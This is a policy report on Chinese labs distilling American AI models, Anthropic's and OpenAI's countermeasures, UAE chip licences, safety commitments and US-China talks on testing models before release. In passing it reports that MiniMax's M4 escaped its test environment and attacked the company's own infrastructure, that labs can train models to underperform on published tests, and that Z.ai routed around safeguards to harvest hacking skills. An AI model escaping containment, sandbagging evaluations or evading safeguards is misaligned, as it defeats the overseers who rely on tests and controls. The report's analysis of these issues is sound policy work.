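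On 12 October Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation. It made Claude's reasoning harder to collect, improved its detection of large-scale copying and made copying harder for suspected copiers. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to Zhou. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the reduction in harvested data at around 90 to 99%, based on "early evidence". A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), specifies that this figure refers to Claude's reasoning.

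That would be a large effect, but only Anthropic can measure it, and it can count only the copying it detects. The remainder could still be useful. A tenth of the 190 million exchanges would be 19 million, more than the total Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected.

Labs can also buy saved conversations from resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this route harder to stop than direct copying. Uren explains that the resellers mainly serve ordinary Chinese customers, such as students, academics and programmers, who can pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. Logs for distillation are a by-product of this business, which would probably survive even if no AI lab bought them.

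One company's defences can also lead Chinese labs to copy its competitors' models instead. Z.ai tried to collect hacking skills from Fable 5, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic has asked other US companies to adopt similar defences. This would help Anthropic commercially, but a cut-off can't work without it. Even then, Chinese labs could train on American open-weight models, which they can run without an account that a US company could close.

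Zhou reports that Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards lost it revenue, took a lot of engineering work and could disrupt legitimate users, although the company puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%.

### OpenAI's measures and the labs' replies

OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. It has shown users only summaries of its reasoning models' thinking, and since April 2025 it has required some organisations to verify their identity before using its most advanced models. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google found similar attempts against its Gemini models. The News International reported that OpenAI has since tightened its detection and blocking, but OpenAI has not published a measurement of the effect comparable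 to Anthropic's.

None of the labs is known to have answered the September accusations in detail. DeepSeek addressed an earlier accusation in September 2025, when Nature published its R1 paper. It said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The explanation is plausible for R1, but it does not address what Anthropic reported about July 2026. The Chinese government has responded by threatening "countermeasures" if the US tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale.

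### How much distillation contributes

American officials make the strongest claim about how much Chinese labs rely on American models. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It describes distillation as the "core" of their development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Anthropic made a milder claim in February, writing that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

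Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list the American models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the listed models came out later. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek could have used some of these later models to train updated versions of V3, but not to train the original V3 or R1.

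The agencies also write that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The Commerce Department's order made Fable 5 unavailable for the second half of June, and Moonshot announced K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 became available again. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but it could hardly have used them to build most of the model.

These problems do not refute the main accusation, since several American companies independently report large-scale copying. But as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, the disclosures do not quantify how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American models' outputs. Only the Chinese labs could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the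 results.

The number of exchanges is at best a rough guide to how much the labs gained. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July were about 15 times the number of examples in its 2025 demonstration, so the labs had enough material to make a difference. But the student model in that demonstration was far weaker than its teacher. A lab that is already close to the frontier has less to learn from each answer, and it still needs good engineers and a lot of computing power.

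DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July that Chinese AI trails the US by 6 to 18 months, mainly because it lacks computing power rather than talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. Liang has a motive to say so, since he would like more chips.

### The reported DeepSeek estimate

In the most specific estimate, made internally in October, DeepSeek's researchers reportedly found that their lag behind the best American models, then about 3 to 6 months, could grow to 9 months if they completely lost access to distillation. The News International published this on 26 November. A day later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gave a figure of up to nine months, but its headline attributed the lag to export controls and immature Chinese chip technology as well as the crackdown on distillation.

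Both accounts appear to be second-hand. The estimate probably comes from late-November reporting by The Information and Reuters, which relied on unnamed insiders. DeepSeek is not known to have published the estimate or explained how its researchers measured the lag.

If the estimate is right, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months, a third to two-thirds of the lag it would otherwise have. It also implies that DeepSeek could get within nine months of the frontier without the outputs of American models. But the estimate's starting point is doubtful, because the US testing centre CAISI had already put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, when the lab could still distil American models.

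Independent analysts have not produced a comparable number. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data and those that come from the United States. The second group includes capabilities gained through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and bought training environments. They single out distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it is relatively easy to fix. They argue that, for a company considering a deferral, the current lag matters less than how quickly Chinese labs would catch up while American labs waited.

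The October safeguards are too recent to show whether cutting off access slows Chinese labs. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro three weeks later, but it had presumably collected most of the training data before the safeguards began. The chip rule of 19 November will make later evidence harder to interpret. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, the cause could be the loss of distillation data, rented chips or both. The same uncertainty already applies to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

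### What governments have added

The US government has mostly offered statements and advice. In April the White House promised to share information with AI companies, help them develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. Uren mocks the last promise as a commitment to explore measures without taking any. The September advisory recommends, but does not require, that companies detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers and share intelligence with one another.

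Penalties have been threatened and proposed in bills, but none have been imposed. Uren cites a Reuters report that the administration planned in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Anthropic has asked lawmakers to penalise the labs, pointing to Alibaba's New York listing and American operations.

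Zhou reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has suggested that companies' own defences could reduce the need for government intervention. If the administration follows this advice, how well the cut-off works will depend on the American company with the weakest defences.

### Commercial motives and unsettled law

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese labs they accuse of copying their models, so blocking those labs protects their business as well as national security. Anthropic's terms forbid any customer, which would include a French company as well as a Chinese one, to use Claude to develop a competing model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it announced safeguards that would enforce this rule by making the model less effective without telling the user. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) believed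 that Anthropic had never before announced silent interventions of this kind.

However, Anthropic lost paying customers through its 2025 ownership ban, which is some evidence that it is not acting only for profit. It also has a reasonable safety argument, because the refusals and filters that limit misuse of Claude do not carry over to a model trained on Claude's outputs. But outsiders can't easily check whether a particular block serves safety or market share. A company that cuts someone off does not have to publish its evidence or hear the other side, as the European Commission must before it imposes a fine.

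The law on copying outputs is also unclear. Fortune (2026) describes the line between theft and standard industry practice as blurred, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that prominent early research on reasoning models drew on Gemini. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a purely machine-written answer probably has no copyright to infringe. American AI companies have argued that training on copyrighted books is fair use, and in 2025 a federal judge largely agreed with Anthropic about books it had bought.

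The companies have a better case under contract and fraud law. The labs allegedly broke the terms of service, and resellers used false identities and stolen payment cards. But a company that sued a lab in Hangzhou for breach of contract would have trouble collecting damages. Blocking an account avoids that problem, which helps explain why the companies rely on technical defences.

### No say over release dates

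Like the chip rule, a cut-off may slow a Chinese lab's training but gives nobody a say over when it releases a model. The lab can also keep the answers it has already saved and use them in its next model.

Anthropic bars Moonshot from using Claude because of who owns Moonshot, and would continue to do so even if Moonshot deferred every release. Access would be a stronger bargaining tool if a lab could earn it by behaving well. Anthropic could in theory offer Moonshot legal access in return for a 30-day test of each new model before Moonshot publishes the weights, but it could hardly do so while telling Congress that Chinese labs threaten national security.

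Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows that whether a lab distills American models has little to do with whether it delays a release. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling hacking skills from American models shortly before the release. Z.ai then chose to hold back the weights for two weeks, although no American company had offered it anything in return.

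## Falcon, K2 and chip licences for the United Arab Emirates

Since 2024 the US government has allowed exports of American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates in return for commitments on security, reporting and Chinese customers. It could in principle also ask for commitments about the models that Emirati labs train on those chips. This would give it some influence over releases by two developers it cannot regulate directly.

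### The developers and their models

Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, the applied research arm of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. K2 comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, which the Abu Dhabi government founded in 2019 and funds. The university developed one K2 model, K2 Think, with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

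Falcon 180B led Hugging Face's ranking of open models when it came out in September 2023. Training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 fifteen months later. The institute then turned to smaller models that run on modest hardware. The largest in its Falcon-H1 family, from May 2025, has 34 billion parameters.

K2 Think, released in September 2025, has 32 billion parameters and builds on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Its developers said it matched much larger models. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that its training data had included some of the test questions, and found that in a fair comparison it did no better than other models of its size. In December 2025 the university released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Training it on 12 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10^24 operations,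 half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Artificial Analysis gave K2-V2 46 points on its index at the time, compared with 73 for the leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Neither developer appears to have released a model near the frontier since. A 30-day wait for the next Falcon or K2 would do little for security today, because attackers can already download stronger models from Moonshot and Z.ai.

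That could change as the UAE gets more computing power. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each can do about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% of full speed all 35,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days. They could repeat DeepSeek's V3 run in little more than a day. The Emirati labs would still need the researchers and data to make good use of such a cluster, and K2-V2's score suggests that they are not yet ready to do so.

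### How a licence can carry conditions

Emirati developers depend on American chips but have sometimes used them outside the UAE. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. G42 and the university trained Jais, an Arabic model, on a supercomputer in California with chips from the American company Cerebras. Renting a computer in California does not require a chip export licence, so the US government would have to act through the company that runs the computer.

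BIS has required licences for chips sent to the UAE since late 2023. It can refuse a licence or attach conditions, such as who may use the chips and what the buyer must report. BIS has no general authority over how a data centre in Abu Dhabi treats its customers, but the buyer accepts the conditions to get the chips. If the buyer breaks them, BIS can revoke the licence or refuse the next one.

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 was an early test of this approach. US officials had worried about G42's links to China, and the company had agreed to remove Huawei equipment and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft and G42 also gave the US and UAE governments assurances in a binding agreement on security, export law and "responsible AI". The agreement's full text is not public. The deal gave the United States a private company that could help enforce G42's commitments.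 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who joined G42's board, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties in London if G42 broke its promises.

A licence for a data centre that Microsoft runs in the UAE had more specific terms. Axios reported in December 2024 that Microsoft had to keep out people working for organisations headquartered in China, among others.

### From licences to licence-free chips

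During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI. Under a preliminary deal, the UAE could import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Press reports at the time put the number at up to 500,000 a year, with a fifth going to G42. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of US technology, and pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

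| Date | Who could receive chips | Amount | Main public conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Security; no access for staff of Chinese organisations |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Updated security safeguards |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight US companies | No public limit | No licence needed, but restrictions on Chinese users remain |

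The newer GB300 does about eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, so Microsoft's September licence covered the equivalent of roughly 7,500 GB300s. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, got the same allowance as G42 in November 2025.

BIS changed the system with the July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The rule moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries that includes the NATO allies. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their lists of sensitive goods. The rule also exempted the approved buyers from chip licences. The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle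 and xAI.

Other Emirati buyers still need a licence or a place on the approved list. To be added, a company asks BIS for an advisory opinion, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes this as entity-by-entity approval.

The list does not name the Technology Innovation Institute or the university. The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or organisations that work for the government under contracts or grants. The institute could argue that it is part of a government agency, but a state-funded university looks more like a grant recipient. They may not need their own approval if they train on computers owned by G42 or an American cloud company, because someone who rents a chip remotely may not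 count as its "end user". An agreement with G42 may therefore be the most practical place to put a condition on K2.

Chinese companies in the UAE get no benefit from the July rule. They still need licences, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that a law firm summarises on Mondaq. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) adds that approved buyers may also need a licence if they know the chips will train a Chinese company's model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

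The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the two firms become US companies by then or BIS renews the approvals. The rule does not specify what becoming a US company would involve. A few days after BIS announced the rule, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. Selling a minority stake would not by itself make G42 American. If the group moved its legal home to the United States, BIS could send it the kind of letter that BIS sent Anthropic in June.

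### The Abu Dhabi campus and the November rule

Most of the new chips will go to a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest AI data centre site outside the United States. It includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. At full capacity, the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

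In early December G42's data centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* and Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) report that the buildings' power and cooling are now being tested before normal operation. If each GB300 draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, 200 megawatts can power roughly 100,000 of them. That is nearly three times the number BIS allowed G42 in 2025, though American companies will use much of the space.

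*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the government is replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, after Iran named the campus as a target. The two finished buildings can still be part of that network, but inspections would be harder because officials would have to account for chips at many sites. BIS already stations export control staff in the UAE.

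The November rule on chips rented abroad names five countries as having a higher risk of diversion. The UAE is not one of them, so approved buyers appear to keep their July exemptions. The limit on computing power for Chinese companies still applies, even to G42, because the July approvals do not override controls on particular uses and users. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE, which got its favoured status only in July, would lose a lot from a downgrade.

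The effect on Emirati buyers who are not on the list is less clear. In July BIS kept the licence requirement for selling them the most powerful chips by relying on the worldwide requirement in the Biden administration's licensing scheme. BIS repealed that scheme in November. Morrison Foerster's overview of the countries to which exports now need a licence does not mention the UAE, which left the relevant country group in July. BIS has probably kept the requirement in some form, since it took care to preserve it four months earlier.

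### No public condition on testing or release

None of the public conditions, including those in the July rule, requires an Emirati developer to have a model evaluated or to wait before releasing it. The closest is the promise of "responsible AI" in the Microsoft agreement, which is too vague to delay a release unless the unpublished text is far more specific. Individual licences are also confidential, so they could contain such a condition, but there is no sign that the UAE's labs have delayed a release so that American testers could evaluate a model.

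When Washington granted the licences, its main worry was that chips or computing power would reach China, and the conditions address that risk. But an Emirati lab can legally train a model and then publish it, making it available to China and everyone else, without breaking any of the known terms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could write a condition on models much like its other chip conditions. In January 2026 it required Chinese buyers of H200s to screen their customers and guard against unauthorised remote use, and it capped shipments at half the volume sold in the United States. Each of these terms is specific enough for an official to check. For the UAE, G42 could promise that nobody will use its chips to train a model with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer gives the finished model to CAISI, the US testing centre, 30 days before releasing it. G42 would put the same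 promise in its contracts with the university and the Technology Innovation Institute.

G42 could monitor this without reading customers' data, because it knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy G42's whole 2025 chip allowance for a month. A developer could get round the condition by splitting the work between operators, so the American cloud companies in the UAE would need the same terms. A developer could also improve an open model such as Kimi with far less computing power. Catching that would require a lower threshold or a capability test, and either would cover many more models.

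The condition would also have to specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. Under a simple waiting period, the developer could publish on day 31 whatever the result. BIS would have to ask explicitly for the power to stop a release, and the Emirati government would be much less likely to agree to that.

BIS could punish an early release only by withholding later chips, as with a similar condition on Moonshot. That threat would be more persuasive in Abu Dhabi than in Beijing, because the UAE has planned 5 gigawatts of data centres around American hardware and has so far finished the buildings for 4% of that capacity.

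However, BIS gave up some of its opportunities in July, when it stopped requiring licences for the most important buyers. It estimated that the whole rule, which also covers military and industrial goods, would cut licence applications by about 50 a year. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the change leaves no room for debate within the administration about companies such as G42. The next obvious opportunity is 6 April 2027, when G42 and Core42 may have to apply again. BIS could also amend the rule before then, or attach terms when it adds a new company to the list.

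### What Washington would risk

One risk is that the UAE would turn to China. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered the UAE and other countries perhaps a few thousand of its older Ascend chips, and that the UAE had shown little interest. Huawei cannot yet replace an order for 35,000 GB300s, and G42 would endanger its relationship with Microsoft if it switched to Huawei. Chinese models are easier to obtain than Chinese chips. K2 Think uses Qwen, and BIS's chip conditions have not prevented this.

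Investment probably matters more. In the July rule BIS valued the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion and praised its help against Iran. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Funds in the region are reportedly discussing joining another financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). American AI companies that want this money have little reason to lobby for strict terms.

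Democrats in Congress also see a conflict of interest. BIS promised in July to favourably review chip applications involving MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, and called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify. She was concerned that chips could reach China, and did not ask for a condition on models. But the financial ties make it harder to trust that the administration would enforce such a condition.

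A condition would also set a precedent. Saudi Arabia's Humain, which wants 600,000 Nvidia chips, would expect to face the same demand, and other governments would wonder whether buying American hardware meant giving Washington a say over their models. Emirati officials could fairly ask why a university in Abu Dhabi should accept a binding wait when OpenAI, a partner in the same campus, takes part in reviews that are officially voluntary. Washington could answer more easily if BIS applied the same term to every large foreign buyer and Congress imposed a similar duty at home.

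Still, the UAE would give up very little by accepting a 30-day test now, because a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover none of the Falcon and K2 models described here. It would give up more once an Emirati lab had a model close to the frontier and competitors were about to release theirs, so Washington would get better terms by asking early. April 2027 would be a good time to ask, if the administration wanted to.

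American politics is moving towards tighter chip controls, but the focus is still on China. After Jensen Huang left Nvidia in November, lawmakers pushed to add several chip bills to the annual defence law, Hancock reports. The bills cover issues such as sales to China and checks on where chips are, but do not require tests of foreign models. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that he expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts while watching more closely how customers use the chips.

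### What the UAE could do itself

The UAE appears to have no general AI law and no requirement to submit a model before release. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and its 2024 charter on AI sets out principles such as safety, privacy and human oversight but no penalties for ignoring them. Binding rules cover narrower subjects. For example, a federal law protects personal data, and Dubai's international financial centre has its own rules for autonomous systems that process such data.

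Abu Dhabi could delay Falcon or K2 without a new law, because it controls the institute and funds the university. It could tell both to give American or British testers their models before release, or to hold back the weights for a month. The French government has less direct power over Mistral.

No Emirati official or lab is known to have backed the September call for slower development or offered a model for American review before release. The UAE is also not known to have responded to the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by American AI companies. The UAE says it wants to become a leading AI power, and publishing capable models helps it attract researchers and customers. It would have more reason to accept a release delay if Washington made faster chip approvals conditional on one.

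## Promises and agreements that outside labs and their governments could join

In May 2024, two Emirati organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, promised to hold back models that they cannot make safe enough. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, made the same promise. Nobody can enforce it, but labs from the United States, Europe, China and the Gulf all made it.

### The Seoul commitments

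The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's press release lists 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A few others, such as Nvidia, joined later. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the original list, although the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

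Each company promised to decide in advance which severe risks it would consider intolerable, and to explain how it would test for and reduce them. It would publish this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its own thresholds.

The last promise goes further than a 30-day wait because it has no end date. But each company sets its own thresholds, and Tech Monitor (2024) noted that the signatories had not agreed on a common definition. Two labs could find the same danger in similar models, make opposite decisions and both keep their promises. The commitments also give outside evaluators no say over a release and created no body to check whether companies comply.

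By December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. G42 was one of them, but Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai were not, and none of the three appears to have published one since.

G42's framework covers biological weapons and hacking. G42 has to pause development of a dangerous model if it cannot protect the model well enough against theft, and restrict deployment if its safeguards against misuse are too weak. However, G42 does not publish Falcon, and the university that publishes K2 did not sign in Seoul.

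Mistral still lacks the framework it promised in Seoul, but this matters less than it did in 2025. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the AI Office a similar framework for any model with systemic risk. If Large 4 is above the EU threshold, the AI Office can demand much of what Mistral promised.

### The Chinese companies' own commitments

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed domestic AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only company to sign both these and the Seoul commitments. Singer finds the two texts similar, and in places identical, and concludes that the Chinese drafters probably worked from the Seoul version. Like the Seoul signatories, the Chinese companies promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can do and set up internal safety bodies. They added promises on data security and on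 safety measures for open-source projects.

The Chinese version leaves out both the thresholds and the promise not to release a model that exceeds them. Singer suggests that the government wanted to promote AI to help the economy, and that red lines would have looked like overregulation.

The Chinese commitments have state backing. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work on them. Working groups from that alliance drew up an earlier pledge in 2019 and 2020, and the government later used those groups' recommendations as the basis for binding rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. Chinese companies therefore have reason to treat such a pledge as a sign of future law.

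Two of these developers have recently become more cautious about publishing weights. In early December 2026 DeepSeek published a systemic risk policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. MiniMax announced M4, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. In the company's tests, M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that nobody had publicly broken, escaped from its test environment and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and will offer them only to a limited number of Chinese research institutions.

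Ma reports that both companies are delaying the release of their frontier models' weights. A state newspaper has an interest in making Chinese labs look responsible, but anyone can check whether the weights are online. Z.ai also delayed its weights by two weeks in August, so three Chinese labs have held back weights, and no Western authority is known to have ordered any of these delays.

### What Beijing can already require

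Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under the national standard for these tests, the company needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers have to be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

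Most of the 31 risks concern the content of a model's answers, such as subversion, discrimination or the infringement of someone's rights. The standard does not require testing whether a model can break into a computer network or escape its developer's control.

Under this system, Chinese regulators can make even a company as large as Apple wait months to release a product. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Regulators approved Zhipu and MiniMax in the same first group. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration was holding up AI features that Apple had developed with Alibaba for iPhones in China, apparently because of the trade dispute with Washington.

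But the 2023 rules exempt research and any service not offered to the public in China. They cover DeepSeek's app in Shanghai but don't clearly cover the weights DeepSeek uploads for the rest of the world. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) therefore seems only half right. China has a working approval system for chatbots, but as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out, it has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. At least eight ministries, security services and other bodies have a stake in the subject.

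China's government is moving towards control over weights. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. A company would have to register before exporting a listed technology. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

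*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the country's controls cover the transfer of a model but not access through an API, website or app. A Western regulator worried about open weights would want roughly the same distinction.

The same account reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could publish and license their models abroad. That was six days after the ministries announced the draft, so registration can be quick, and officials can hardly have run long safety tests. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministries are not known to have issued a final list since.

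The draft may help explain why MiniMax offers M4's restricted abilities only inside China. If so, Chinese export control has already changed a release, though this would not much reassure US officials, since Chinese institutions get abilities that foreigners do not.

Courts could also put some pressure on developers. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court under which the provider of an AI program is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous. A court would apply this rule after the harm, so the rule could delay a release only if developers feared being sued.

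It is hard to predict how far Beijing will go. In a July speech Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which many observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi next spoke about security and keeping AI controllable, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and security. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, thought a change in the rules might be imminent. The October draft came three months later.

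### Talks between governments in late 2026

Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks on AI safety. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

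Trump and Xi accepted the proposal at the White House later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the two governments have publicly come to discussing deferrals. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Exchanging test methods also does not oblige anyone to wait for test results before releasing a model.

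A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the alert channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which also quotes Bessent's view that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American labs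 to stay ahead. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Finland and Norway proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries signed on. The EU supports the proposal, and the commissioner Henna Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). She also mentioned talks in the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States and France but not China or the UAE.

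A monitoring body could usefully publish test results and record incidents, but it could not make a lab delay a release unless governments gave it that power. The United States, which opposes such rules, does not back it, and apparently neither does China, so it would have little influence over the most advanced labs. It might still let a smaller country such as the UAE accept tests without taking instructions from Washington.

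### What an agreement on deferral would need

Suppose the United States and China wanted every lab under their control to wait 30 days before releasing a model with strong hacking abilities. They would have to agree on which models to cover, how the wait works, who tests the models and how to tell whether someone has broken the rule.

Training computation is the easiest trigger to define. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it as a proxy because the science of AI safety is not yet good enough for governments to negotiate over safety itself. But computation is a poor guide to hacking ability when labs train efficiently or distil other models. A threshold of 10^26 operations would probably exempt Kimi K3, even though the model completed a simulated attack on a company network.

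A capability test would fit the purpose better, but publishing it and keeping it secret both cause problems. Labs can train their models to do badly on a published test, and if one government keeps the test secret, the other has to take the result on trust. The American test for "covered frontier models" is classified, so China could not simply adopt it. A joint set of tasks, with new ones drawn for each model, might work, but to agree on it the two governments would have to reveal to each other what kinds of attack they fear.

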